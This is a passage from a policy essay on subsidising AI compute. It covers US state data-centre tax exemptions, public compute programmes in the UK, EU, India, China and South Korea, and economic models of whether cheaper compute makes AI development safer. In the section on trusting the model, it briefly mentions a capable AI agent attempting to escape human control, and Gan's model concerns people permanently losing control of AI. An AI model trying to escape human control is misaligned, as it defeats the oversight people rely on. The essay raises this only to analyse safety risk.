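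Electricity is harder to divert, and cheaper servers are of little use to a company that can't power them. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit by the investigative arm of the state's legislature, found that meeting even half of the expected demand for power would be difficult. Without the state's clean-energy rules, meeting half would require a large new gas plant every two years for fifteen years. In Texas, the grid operator told senators in April 2026 that large users were seeking connections for about 410 gigawatts, according to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*.

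Shortages also affect which parts of OpenAI's request would have been useful. A credit for factories that make transformers or servers would have helped end the shortage, though slowly. A credit for data centres would have increased demand for equipment that was already hard to get.

### A larger discount from the states

State tax breaks affect where companies build data centres, because a company can gain or lose them by choosing another site. Northern Virginia is the largest data-centre market in the world, and since 2010 Virginia has let qualifying data centres buy servers, cooling equipment and generators without paying sales tax. To qualify, a data centre normally has to bring $150 million of investment and 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the average local wage.

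Virginia's sales tax is at least 5.3%, so the exemption saves $5.30 on a $100 server. A profitable firm could have deducted the tax, which reduces its saving to about $4.20. That is still nearly twice what it gets from federal expensing. A firm with no taxable profits saves the full $5.30 now. Both save again whenever they replace their servers, which JLARC says usually happens every five years.

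Almost every company that can claim the exemption does. JLARC reports that companies with about 90% of the industry's capacity in Virginia used it and saved $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Virginia Department of Taxation puts the saving at $1.3 billion in 2024 and $1.9 billion in 2025. High use alone is not evidence that the exemption changed how much compute companies bought or where they put it.

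Data-centre companies told JLARC that sales-tax exemptions are among their top considerations, along with power, land, skilled workers and the location of their customers, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. JLARC's comparison of markets is more independent evidence. California and northern New Jersey offer no exemption, and their data-centre markets are small for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York's financial industry. But land and electricity are also expensive there, so the lack of an exemption may not be the main cause.

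Companies have sometimes acted on the threat to leave. Raw Story's *How a tax break for data centers snowballed* reports that Yahoo and Microsoft stopped building extensions to their data centres in Washington State after officials ruled that they didn't qualify for an earlier tax break. In 2008, the state's governor proposed a rebate for rural data centres. The halt shows that the companies cared about the money, but it also effectively pressured legislators, so it does not prove that the companies would have stayed away for good.

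Tax breaks do not seem to make an unsuitable site attractive. In 2020 Virginia reduced the requirements in economically distressed areas to $75 million and ten jobs, but JLARC found that very few data centres had qualified under the new rules. Many of these areas lack large flat sites near high-voltage power lines.

AI could make companies' choice of data centre location more sensitive to tax. A data centre that handles financial transactions has to be close to its customers, because even short delays matter. JLARC notes that training a large language model doesn't require this proximity. A company choosing a site for training can therefore consider more states. If several of them can offer land and power, a 5% difference in the cost of servers could decide which one it chooses.

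### How many data centres would have come anyway?

Estimates of the exemptions' influence vary widely. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation, JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. JLARC's summary of that audit, *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), more cautiously calls the exemption "relatively effective". A report for the State of Georgia, by contrast, assumes that 70% of data-centre activity would have happened anyway. Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia's data centers traced to 2018 tax break* (2025) notes that this differs from an earlier study by the same university institute.

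Estimates for other industries are closer to Georgia's figure. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of business incentives in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development* (2018). He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decision of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it, and that many of the studies probably overstate the effect.

Data centres could well respond more than Bartik's typical firm, because they spend an unusually large part of their budgets on taxable equipment and every state bordering Virginia offers its own exemption. But 90% is hard to accept as a measured result, since JLARC itself wrote in 2024 that it was impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption mattered.

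Whether the exemption makes or loses money for Virginia depends on which estimate is used for the share of investment it attracted. State officials expect investments made in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 to bring in $5.3 billion in state and local tax by 2029, compared with $3.2 billion in exempted sales tax. If the exemption attracted 90% of the investment, Virginia would have collected tax on only the other 10% without it, so the exemption leaves state and local governments about $1.3 billion better off. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates.

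| Share of investment due to the exemption | Basis | Net effect on state and local revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Virginia Department of Taxation | gain of $1.3 billion |
| 75% | break-even point | about zero |
| 30% | State of Georgia | loss of $3.9 billion |
| 25% | top of Bartik's range | loss of $4.3 billion |
| 2% | bottom of Bartik's range | loss of $6.3 billion |

Bartik counts firms rather than dollars of investment, so the last two rows are only rough. But the exemption pays for itself only if it causes about three-quarters of the investment, three times the top of his range. The result is worse for the state budget alone, because localities collect most of the tax that data centres pay. JLARC estimates that the state gets back 48 cents for each dollar it gives up, compared with 41 cents for its average incentive.

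### The states pull back

The exemptions have become much more expensive than legislators expected. According to Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*, a Virginia senator recalled that the 2008 estimate was at most $1.54 million a year, about a thousandth of the current cost. National Law Review reports that Texas expected to lose $14.6 million in its 2014–15 budget cycle and now projects a loss of $3.3 billion for 2028–29. The exemptions usually have no ceiling, so their cost rises with each new site and each more expensive generation of chips.

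Several states limited their exemptions in 2026:

- Washington ended the exemption for replacement equipment in existing data centres but kept it for new ones, according to TechRadar's *'A self-inflicted hit': Washington state just rolled back sales tax exemptions*.
- Arizona froze its exemption through 2029, as Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reports.
- Virginia kept its exemption but introduced the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.
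- Texas legislators filed at least five repeal bills on 9 November, and 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed one of them by that evening.

When Virginia's Senate voted to end the exemption, a trade group said this would "effectively halt investment". Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Officials Debate Whether It's Time to Scrap Tax Breaks* (2026) notes that Amazon bought land for another Virginia data centre that same month. One purchase is weak evidence against that prediction, particularly as Amazon may have expected the exemption to survive, which it did.

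The details of these changes affect how companies respond. Washington's rule makes it cheaper to equip a new building than to put the same servers in an old one, so it may encourage companies to build rather than upgrade. In Texas, one bill would let the 138 data centres that already hold certificates keep the exemption until their terms expire. Another, as its author describes it, would end the exemption for them too. Companies can't move finished data centres, so the second bill would raise money without driving existing ones away. But it could make companies less likely to trust the next state that promises twenty years of tax relief, which matters because they told JLARC that they consider costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site.

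Not everyone thinks of the exemptions as subsidies. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that states almost always exempt manufacturers' machinery from sales tax and that servers deserve the same treatment. JLARC agrees that the exemption fits this principle. This is a good argument about fairness, but whether or not the exemption counts as a subsidy, a company choosing between two states will compare its costs in each.

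### One state's gain and the national total

Suppose a cloud company has secured 100,000 AI chips and has to decide where to put them. Virginia and Ohio can both supply enough power, and the company would slightly prefer Ohio if the taxes were the same. If only Virginia offers a tax exemption, the company builds there. Virginia gains a data centre it would not have gained without the exemption, but the country has the same 100,000 chips it would have had anyway.

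Data-centre representatives told JLARC that if Virginia's exemption expired, new development would probably move to other markets, so even a 90% estimate for Virginia would be almost no evidence of an effect on national compute. JLARC also counted 34 states with an exemption and four more with no sales tax. A company can therefore avoid the tax in most of the country, and a state gains little advantage by offering what its neighbours offer too.

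Together, however, the exemptions make American compute cheaper. If every state repealed them, companies would have no untaxed state to move to, and equipping a data centre would cost several per cent more. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) puts the possible increase in costs at 7% or more. Companies might then buy somewhat less equipment or build more of their data centres abroad. While chips remain scarce, suppliers might absorb part of the tax by charging less, for the same reason that they can capture part of a subsidy.

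A single state can add to the national total if it relieves a shortage that is holding the industry back. If a company has chips in storage because no site has power for them, a state that can connect a data centre two years earlier lets the company use them two years earlier. A sales-tax exemption doesn't make power available any sooner. In Texas, which has one of the most expensive exemptions in the country, the governor has paused new grid connections for data centres until officials complete an audit.

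## What do developers do with compute that governments pay for?

Governments also supply compute directly, either on supercomputers they fund or by paying part of a developer's bill with a private provider. Small developers have trained complete models with this help. But many subsidised chips in India and South Korea have gone unused, and the amounts offered are too small to matter much to the largest developers.

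### Who gets public compute?

Most of these programmes hand out compute in GPU hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip most developers use for AI, and one GPU hour is the use of one chip for an hour.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mainly serves academic researchers. It began as a pilot in 2024, and NSF, the US science agency that runs it, says it has since supported over 800 projects. GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is now making it permanent. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, start-ups can apply only if they already have a federal grant. Frontier developers take part as suppliers. OpenAI was a partner from the start. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a university guide from UCR Research Computing, lists credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among the resources researchers can request.

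The UK AI Research Resource runs on two supercomputers. The larger, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the government's guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes two routes for small projects and one for large projects in scientific fields such as nuclear fusion and medical research. The route for large projects, which the government calls the *AI Open Access call*, has a budget of up to 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year.

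The EU has set up AI Factories around its public supercomputers. Start-ups and small firms use them free for innovation, while larger companies pay, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. EuroHPC JU promises approval of medium-sized requests within four working days, according to its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Industrial AI projects can use up to 30% of the EU's share of the machines' time, according to a presentation by the ADR Association (2025). The European Commission also plans AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly eighteen times as many as Isambard-AI has.

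India mostly subsidises chips that private companies own. Under the IndiaAI Mission, companies bid to rent out GPUs at a low price, and the government covers up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, according to a 2025 ministry reply in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that this brought the price of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train large models, down to ₹92 an hour (about $1) in July 2025. South Korea leases GPUs from three cloud companies and charges firms very little for them, according to Digital Today.

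Chinese cities issue vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting compute. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) gives their typical value, and News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power* and Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* describe the terms in Shenzhen and Shanghai. Local governments compete for AI firms much as US states compete for data centres. Cheng's *China's OpenClaw push* (2026) counts six districts that drafted subsidy packages in one week of March 2026 to attract firms working with the AI agent OpenClaw. The largest packages offered up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) per recipient.

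| Programme | Size of an award | What the user pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | computing worth about $30,000–500,000 | nothing | Granted AI, UCR Research Computing |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | up to 20,000 GPU hours for small projects, 50,000–1.4 million for large ones | nothing | Isambard |
| AI Factories (EU) | up to 50,000 GPU hours on the fast route, more on the large-scale route | nothing for small firms | EuroHPC JU, LUMI |
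| IndiaAI Mission | varies by project | usually at least 60% of the provider's price | Rajya Sabha |
| City vouchers (China) | typically $140,000–200,000 | at least 40% of the rent for start-ups in Shenzhen, 20% in Shanghai | FPRI, News Minimalist, Notebookcheck |
| National GPU scheme (South Korea) | up to 12 months' use | 5–10% of the market price for firms | Digital Today |

### What three Indian developers built

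The IndiaAI Mission names the developers it supports, which makes it possible to follow them individually. It chose 12 from more than 500 proposals in its first two phases, according to PIB, the government's press office. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the mission had chosen 20 by August 2026.

Sarvam AI received by far the largest early allocation, 4,096 H100s for six months. veda.ng, a personal website that compiles parliamentary answers and press reports, gives the full bill as ₹246.71 crore, or about $27 million at 90 rupees to the dollar (a crore is ten million). The reported subsidy was 40% of that, about $11 million. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the scheme had paid out ₹111.85 crore at that stage, so nearly 90% of the money had gone to Sarvam. The company has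 since launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

Sarvam would probably have trained some model without the subsidy, since that was its business, but it might not have trained one this large in 2025. The full compute bill would have used up two-thirds of the $41 million of investment the company had announced in 2023. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* puts a later funding round at $300 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. A company with that much money could have paid for the compute itself, but Sarvam's government-backed model may have helped it attract the investors.

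It is also unclear how much of the bill Sarvam paid. A person familiar with the scheme told Outlook Business that developers of foundation models (general models that others can adapt) get a 100% subsidy, not 40%. Free Press Journal reports that the government may take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for its compute support. At a $1.5 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than an $11 million subsidy would normally buy. The government may therefore have financed more than 40% of the bill, or it may have negotiated a favourable price for its shares.

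Soket AI built EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model for mathematics, coding and reasoning. Soket trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the final run needed up to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. One H100 chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would take about 800,000 hours. At the Mission's unsubsidised price of ₹153 an hour, the run would cost about $1.4 million, excluding experiments and failed runs. A start-up might have raised that much privately, so Soket might have built the model without the subsidy, but later.

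The third developer, ZenteiQ, trained two smaller models, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, on Google's own AI chips. The Mission may have subsidised these chips too, since Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Google among the companies whose hardware the providers offer. If it did not, ZenteiQ had government support but still got its compute elsewhere.

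Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper every year without government help, so a subsidy mostly speeds developers up by a few years. He would spend more on data in India's languages, which the global market has less reason to supply. This objection is reasonable for models like EKA-1, which do not need the largest amounts of compute, but weaker for a developer trying to keep up with the frontier. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, reported that the compute used to train notable models was doubling every six months, while GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two and a half years. At those rates, keeping pace would have cost a developer sixteen times as much after two and a half years.

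Researchers could test this by comparing developers that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it. India has hundreds of rejected proposals to draw on, but so few winners that any estimate would be rough.

### Why subsidised chips go unused

In March 2026, users were running only about a fifth of the GPUs on IndiaAI's portal, according to Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026). veda.ng, citing The Economic Times, reports that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the IndiaAI Mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418.

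By those figures, more than 20,000 GPUs had no assigned user, and over 5,000 were assigned but not in use. Telecomlive attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Even at the subsidised price, running 100 H100s all year costs about $900,000.

Some people who want GPUs still can't get them. An AI association in Tamil Nadu complained that few colleges in the state had suitable chips, and it applied to the Mission for about 15. The ministry's top official replied that colleges were eligible for the shared pool, according to *10,571 GPUs available for education institutes in TN to train students* in The New Indian Express. But each allocation needs a justification and an individual decision, which suits a research project better than a course that hundreds of students take every year.

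South Korean firms pay only 5–10% of the market rate for government-backed GPUs. Yet just 51.8% of the 10,104 GPUs that the government had allocated were in use in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites the news agency Newsis. Price therefore can't be the main obstacle to using them. The low price may even contribute to the low usage, since a firm loses little by keeping chips it isn't using. The UK sets usage quotas over the life of its large projects, which should make it harder for firms to hold idle chips.

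Notebookcheck reports that China's vouchers aim to fill underused data centres as well as to help small firms. Chinese developers still complain of a chip shortage because they lack high-performance chips, which vouchers can't create. An analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* said that vouchers would help with cost but not with scarcity.

India has responded to low demand by looking for more customers. Mint's *After startups, Centre to subsidize AI chips for government bodies* reports that in June 2026 the ministry asked other government departments how many GPUs they would need. The Mission's dashboard already listed 106 government bodies as users, compared with 47 start-ups and small businesses. Business Standard reports that the government is also likely to encourage providers to rent GPUs at commercial rates to customers anywhere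 in the world because, according to an official, there was not enough demand in India.

The latest bidding round moves more of the risk to the government. Until now, providers have lost money when nobody rented their GPUs. For 10,000 new GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to approved users, so taxpayers will pay for the idle time if demand stays low. An official gave example prices of ₹57 an hour for one type of chip and ₹168 for another. At those rates, the purchase would cost between about ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,400 crore before any payments from users, compared with ₹4,563 crore for the Mission's entire compute budget.

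### How much is this to a frontier developer?

Anthropic was spending about $50 million a day on compute and infrastructure in early 2026. The IndiaAI Mission's whole five-year budget, about $1.15 billion, would have covered just over three weeks of that spending. If a GPU hour is worth $2, a full year's use of every chip in Isambard-AI would be worth about $95 million, less than two days of Anthropic's spending. The largest award in the UK's current call would cover less than an hour and a half of it.

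The same award would last longer at a smaller company such as MiniMax, where it could have paid for about a week of R&D compute. But a $200,000 city voucher would have covered only half a day there. Vouchers of that size suit firms that are adapting an existing model or building a product on one.

A larger programme could matter to a frontier developer. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips could supply 876 million GPU hours a year, worth about $1.75 billion at $2 an hour. That would be a substantial subsidy if one developer received all of it for free, but each developer would benefit less if many firms shared the site or paid close to the market price.

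### What governments ask for in return

Most of the conditions serve national economic aims. UK projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. India wants domestic models and lets applicants keep the intellectual property, although Sarvam may have to give up some shares. In Europe, organisations that use the supercomputers under open-science terms must make their results openly available, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. None of these conditions is a safety test, though individual award agreements may include one.

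Recipients have at least partly kept their promises. veda.ng reports that India selected Sarvam to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, and the company launched one with 105 billion. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that Sarvam also announced a service in November 2026 for running models that anyone can download, including several from China. They think it is fair to ask whether a company with subsidised GPUs should build a business around foreign models, but they put more of the blame on a policy that supports selected companies without creating a wider industry.

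In 2022, Heim and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, told the UK government that if it created a compute fund, larger allocations should come with more review of how researchers foresee and prevent harm. They reasoned that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so they can do more good and more damage. A student project would face few checks, while a team training a large model would have to show that it had planned for misuse.

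The EU's programme handles small requests in the order they arrive and evaluates those above 50,000 GPU hours, so it could add a safety review to that evaluation without slowing down small projects. The right threshold for an intensive review is probably much higher. On the assumptions used above for EKA-1, 50,000 GPU hours allow about 7 × 10²² calculations and the UK's largest award allows about 2 × 10²⁴. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Sarvam's allocation would have passed that level, at about 2.6 × 10²⁵, if the company had used all of it to train a single model.

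Heim and Anderljung also recommended that a national compute fund be able to host models and let people use them remotely, so that someone could monitor misuse and block dangerous requests. This can conflict with the openness that governments often want, because a developer can't supervise how people use a model once anyone can download it. EKA-1 can run on computers with no internet connection, which is useful for a hospital or a ministry with confidential data but prevents anyone outside from monitoring requests.

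The size of the awards limits what safety conditions can achieve. A university or a small start-up may accept a safety review in return for compute it could not otherwise afford. Anthropic or OpenAI would have little reason to accept one for an award equal to a few hours of its normal spending. Unless the awards become far larger, safety conditions will mostly affect developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

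### Compute for safety research

Governments can also give compute to safety researchers outside the companies. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project to fund their work. The project offers grants, and Amazon's cloud business provides computing credits. Anthropic also backs the project, so some of the resources come from industry, as with NAIRR.

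Independent researchers are more likely than a frontier developer to use government-funded compute for work they would not otherwise have done, because a university team usually has no large cluster of its own to switch to capability research. The team may still use public compute in place of cloud time that it would have bought with another grant, but if it had no such grant, it would not have run the experiment without the public compute.

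Compute is not always what these researchers need most. Heim and Anderljung asked whether governments should give researchers money instead, so that they could choose between staff, data and compute. India's programme heavily favours compute, so a safety team there would find it easier to get discounted GPUs than money to hire researchers. According to veda.ng's account of the official budget, compute gets 44% of the total, while the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI programme gets roughly 0.2%, about a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads.

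## Would cheaper compute make AI development safer?

A developer that gets cheaper chips can run more safety experiments, but it can also train a more powerful system that is harder to keep safe. In the main economic model, a price cut for everyone improves safety only if the extra safety work outpaces the extra danger. A discount only for developers that meet a safety standard looks more promising, although this is a judgement and not a result of the model. No study appears to have measured how a frontier developer's safety work responds to the price of compute, so the evidence is theoretical.

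### A race for one prize

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers compete to build a new AI system. Each buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. They choose at the same time, knowing each other's costs and abilities.

A developer's performance is p = B·Xp^β, where Xp is the compute it uses for performance and B is its skill at turning compute into performance. The exponent β sets how quickly returns diminish. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance.

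Its safety is s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ). Xs is the compute it uses for safety, and A and α play the same roles as B and β. The last factor links safety to performance. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier. A high θ means a large safety tax, the performance or money that a developer gives up to make its system safe. The tax may be small for self-driving cars, since few people will buy a car that performs well but crashes.

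The number s is the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, so the probability is s/(1+s), or 80% when s = 4. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so two developers with s = 4 both avoid one 64% of the time. In another version, only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If it performs twice as well as its only rival, it has a two-in-three chance of winning. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a further loss. Extra performance raises a developer's chance of winning but, when θ is positive, also makes a disaster more likely.

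### When a price cut for everyone helps

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with s = 4. Compute then becomes cheap enough that the developer buys four times as much, and it splits this between performance and safety in the same proportions as before. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute alone would also double s, but the better performance divides s by 2^θ.

- At θ = 0.5, s rises to about 5.7, and the chance of avoiding a disaster goes from 80% to about 85%.
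- At θ = 1.5, s falls to about 2.8, and the chance drops to about 74%.

In practice, the developer would also reconsider how it divides its compute between safety and performance. If cheaper compute has made its system safer, it gains less from further safety work and shifts compute towards performance. If the system has become more dangerous, the developer has more reason to protect the prize, so it devotes a larger share to safety. Suppose the price of compute falls by three-quarters for two identical developers who lose only the prize in a disaster. At θ = 0.5, each lowers its safety share from 33% to 28% of its compute, and its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 84% rather than 85%. At θ = 1.5, each raises its safety share from 50% to 57%, but its system still becomes more dangerous, and its chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 78%.

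Jensen and colleagues find that the direction of the effect does not depend on these numbers. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Their introduction appears to reverse this condition, but the abstract, the formal claim and Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, all match the version here. The summary adds that making compute more expensive is likely to help if safety needs a growing share of compute as AI improves.

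### Subsidising one developer

A government could also give cheap compute to a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy cuts the chance of a disaster almost to zero. Rivals can barely compete, so the subsidised developer no longer has to put performance first and can use its cheap compute to make the system safe.

A small compute subsidy for one developer can make AI development less safe. It gives that developer a lead without ending the race, and the others may cut safety work to catch up. Unless θ is low, overall safety in the model first falls as one developer's compute gets cheaper, and rises only once the subsidy is very large.

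A "very large" subsidy to a frontier developer would be expensive. Even the modest subsidies that Jensen and colleagues use to compare developers halve the price one developer pays for compute. At Anthropic's early 2026 rate of spending, halving its compute and infrastructure bill would have cost a government roughly $9 billion a year, and more if Anthropic had responded by buying more compute.

The result also depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that gains from a more powerful system even without rivals, perhaps because customers pay more for it, has a reason to keep improving performance after it has won. A government would also have created a monopoly in a very powerful technology, and the harms of that are not included in the model.

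If a government can afford only a modest subsidy, the best recipient depends on θ and on which developers could cause a disaster. When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend much on safety, and a bigger lead relieves some of the pressure on the stronger developer, the one that gets more performance from its compute. Subsidising the stronger developer is then better than subsidising the weaker one, but at very high θ subsidising neither is better still. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the stronger developer whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which performance makes safety harder.

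Another candidate for a subsidy is the most cautious developer, but in the model, subsidizing an overconfident rival instead can be safer overall. Suppose two developers are equally able to make systems safe, but one thinks safety is easy and the other thinks it is hard. If the cautious developer gets a modest subsidy, its overconfident rival may take more risks to keep up. If the overconfident developer gets the subsidy, it has a lead and feels less pressure, and the cautious developer is less willing to cut corners in response.

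This reverses if the overconfident developer thinks safety takes almost no effort, because it will then do little safety work however far ahead it is. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the cautious developer is better in that case, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. The result also depends on how they define "cautious". When it means expecting a disaster to be worse, subsidising the less cautious developer is often better, and in one of their examples it is better at every value of θ they plot.

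As Jensen and colleagues point out, none of this applies to a developer that cares only about safety. But a government would struggle to tell such a developer from one that also wants to win.

### Discounts that depend on safety

Jensen's summary concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are "probably much better". Jensen and colleagues propose to study such contracts.

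Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on compute. An unconditional 10% discount saves it $100 million, which it can spend on anything. If it has to pass an audit to get the discount, it has a reason to spend up to $100 million on passing. It will accept a standard that costs $60 million to meet, but probably not one that costs $150 million.

Audits leave some problems unsolved. Once a developer has passed the audit, the discount still makes performance cheaper, so the standard would have to become stricter as models improve. If only one developer can pass at a reasonable cost, the scheme becomes a modest subsidy to that developer, and its rivals may respond by taking more risks. The government would also pay developers who already meet the standard.

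### How far to trust the model

The biggest gap is evidence on θ. In many experiments, performance has improved with compute roughly as the model assumes, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on safety. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which training models to be helpful and training them to be harmless scaled similarly with model size. That is encouraging, but the work doesn't test the effect of doing more safety research. It also covers harmful answers from the chatbots of 2022, which may be much easier to prevent than a capable AI agent's attempts to escape human control. θ could also rise as AI improves, in which case cheaper compute might help at first and do harm later.

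The claim about a general price cut assumes identical developers, but real developers differ in skill, money and attitudes to risk. The model also fixes the number of competitors, although cheaper compute could attract new ones. In the earlier example with θ = 0.5, the price cut raises the chance that two developers both avoid a disaster from 64% to 70%. If a third developer with the same safety level joined them, the chance that all three avoid one would be 59%, even before the extra competition changed anyone's behaviour. Public compute programmes mostly support small developers, whose models may be too weak to cause such a disaster. Entry therefore matters more if subsidies help firms reach the frontier.

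In the model, safety work protects only the developer that does it. But developers publish some of their methods and rivals can use them, which makes cheap compute for safety research more valuable than the model implies. The model also leaves out researchers' time, and it treats the race as a single decision instead of one that developers revise over several years. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of input values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. Their claims may not hold for values they didn't test.

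### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A developer can't always buy more compute when the price falls, because it orders most of its compute years ahead and chips are scarce. When it can't, any extra compute for safety has to come from its other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from the compute used to serve customers or from capability research.

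Gan's model follows one developer for 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator can cut the services customers would have received over the period by at most 11.5%, and can delay any advance by at most a year.

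If the compute comes from serving customers, AI advances on the same schedule as before. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but also exposes people to the risks of each level for longer. Customers lose out in both cases. In the second, they wait longer for better models and for the developer to finish capability research and use those chips to serve them.

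Gan finds that taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces risk 25% more than taking one from customers. Which source is better depends on what happens to the research chips when the period ends. If they can all serve customers immediately, customers lose a lot from a delay, and taking compute from research hurts them 68% more than taking it from them directly. If none of the chips can serve customers, it hurts them 6% less. If customers would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after the period ends, they should give up compute. Below that share, capability research should give up compute too.

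| Policy in Gan's model | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Compute from customers, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Compute from research, constant shares, if customers can't use more | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Compute from customers, mostly early | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% halfway | the rest | 51.0% |

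The timing of the developer's safety research matters more here than the source of its compute. Safety research done early protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less than they would later because early models are weaker and there is less compute to serve them with. Cutting capability research as well would lower the 51.0% by less than one percentage point.

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example, not a forecast, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best customer-funded policy lowers it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold doesn't change. But the model assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continues, a fixed policy that Gan tests leaves the chance of catastrophe at about 99%.

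The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from research also depends on how much research uses. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute, slowing it has so little downside that the compute should come from research whatever happens to the chips later. Real developers are on both sides of that threshold. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and 73%, includes free users, internal use and safety research as well as capability research. Estimates put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and about half in 2025.

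The answer also depends on how much customers value the last bit of service they receive. Gan's baseline assumes that quadrupling the service doubles its value. If extra service loses value faster than that, taking more compute from customers harms them more, and the threshold can pass 100%, which would mean capability research should always contribute compute. A larger allowance for lost services has the same effect. But if safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research reduces risk less than taking compute from customers does.

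Gan concludes that, for Anthropic in 2026, the compute should come from capability research. This is a reasonable reading of the filing, but it describes what a regulator should want. It does not show how a developer would respond to an incentive, because the developer in Gan's model follows the regulator's allocation and has no aims of its own.

### Minimum shares for safety

Several people have proposed that developers reserve a fixed share of compute or money for safety. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan notes that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets no such share.

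ptd (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, proposes in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that the requirement should start when AI reaches a certain level. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and ptd gives the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety often takes 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. ptd also assumes that the danger doubles with every five points. At that rate it would grow about 150-fold between 169 and 205, taking the worst AI attack so far, with $3–6 billion of damage by ptd's estimate, to roughly the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster.

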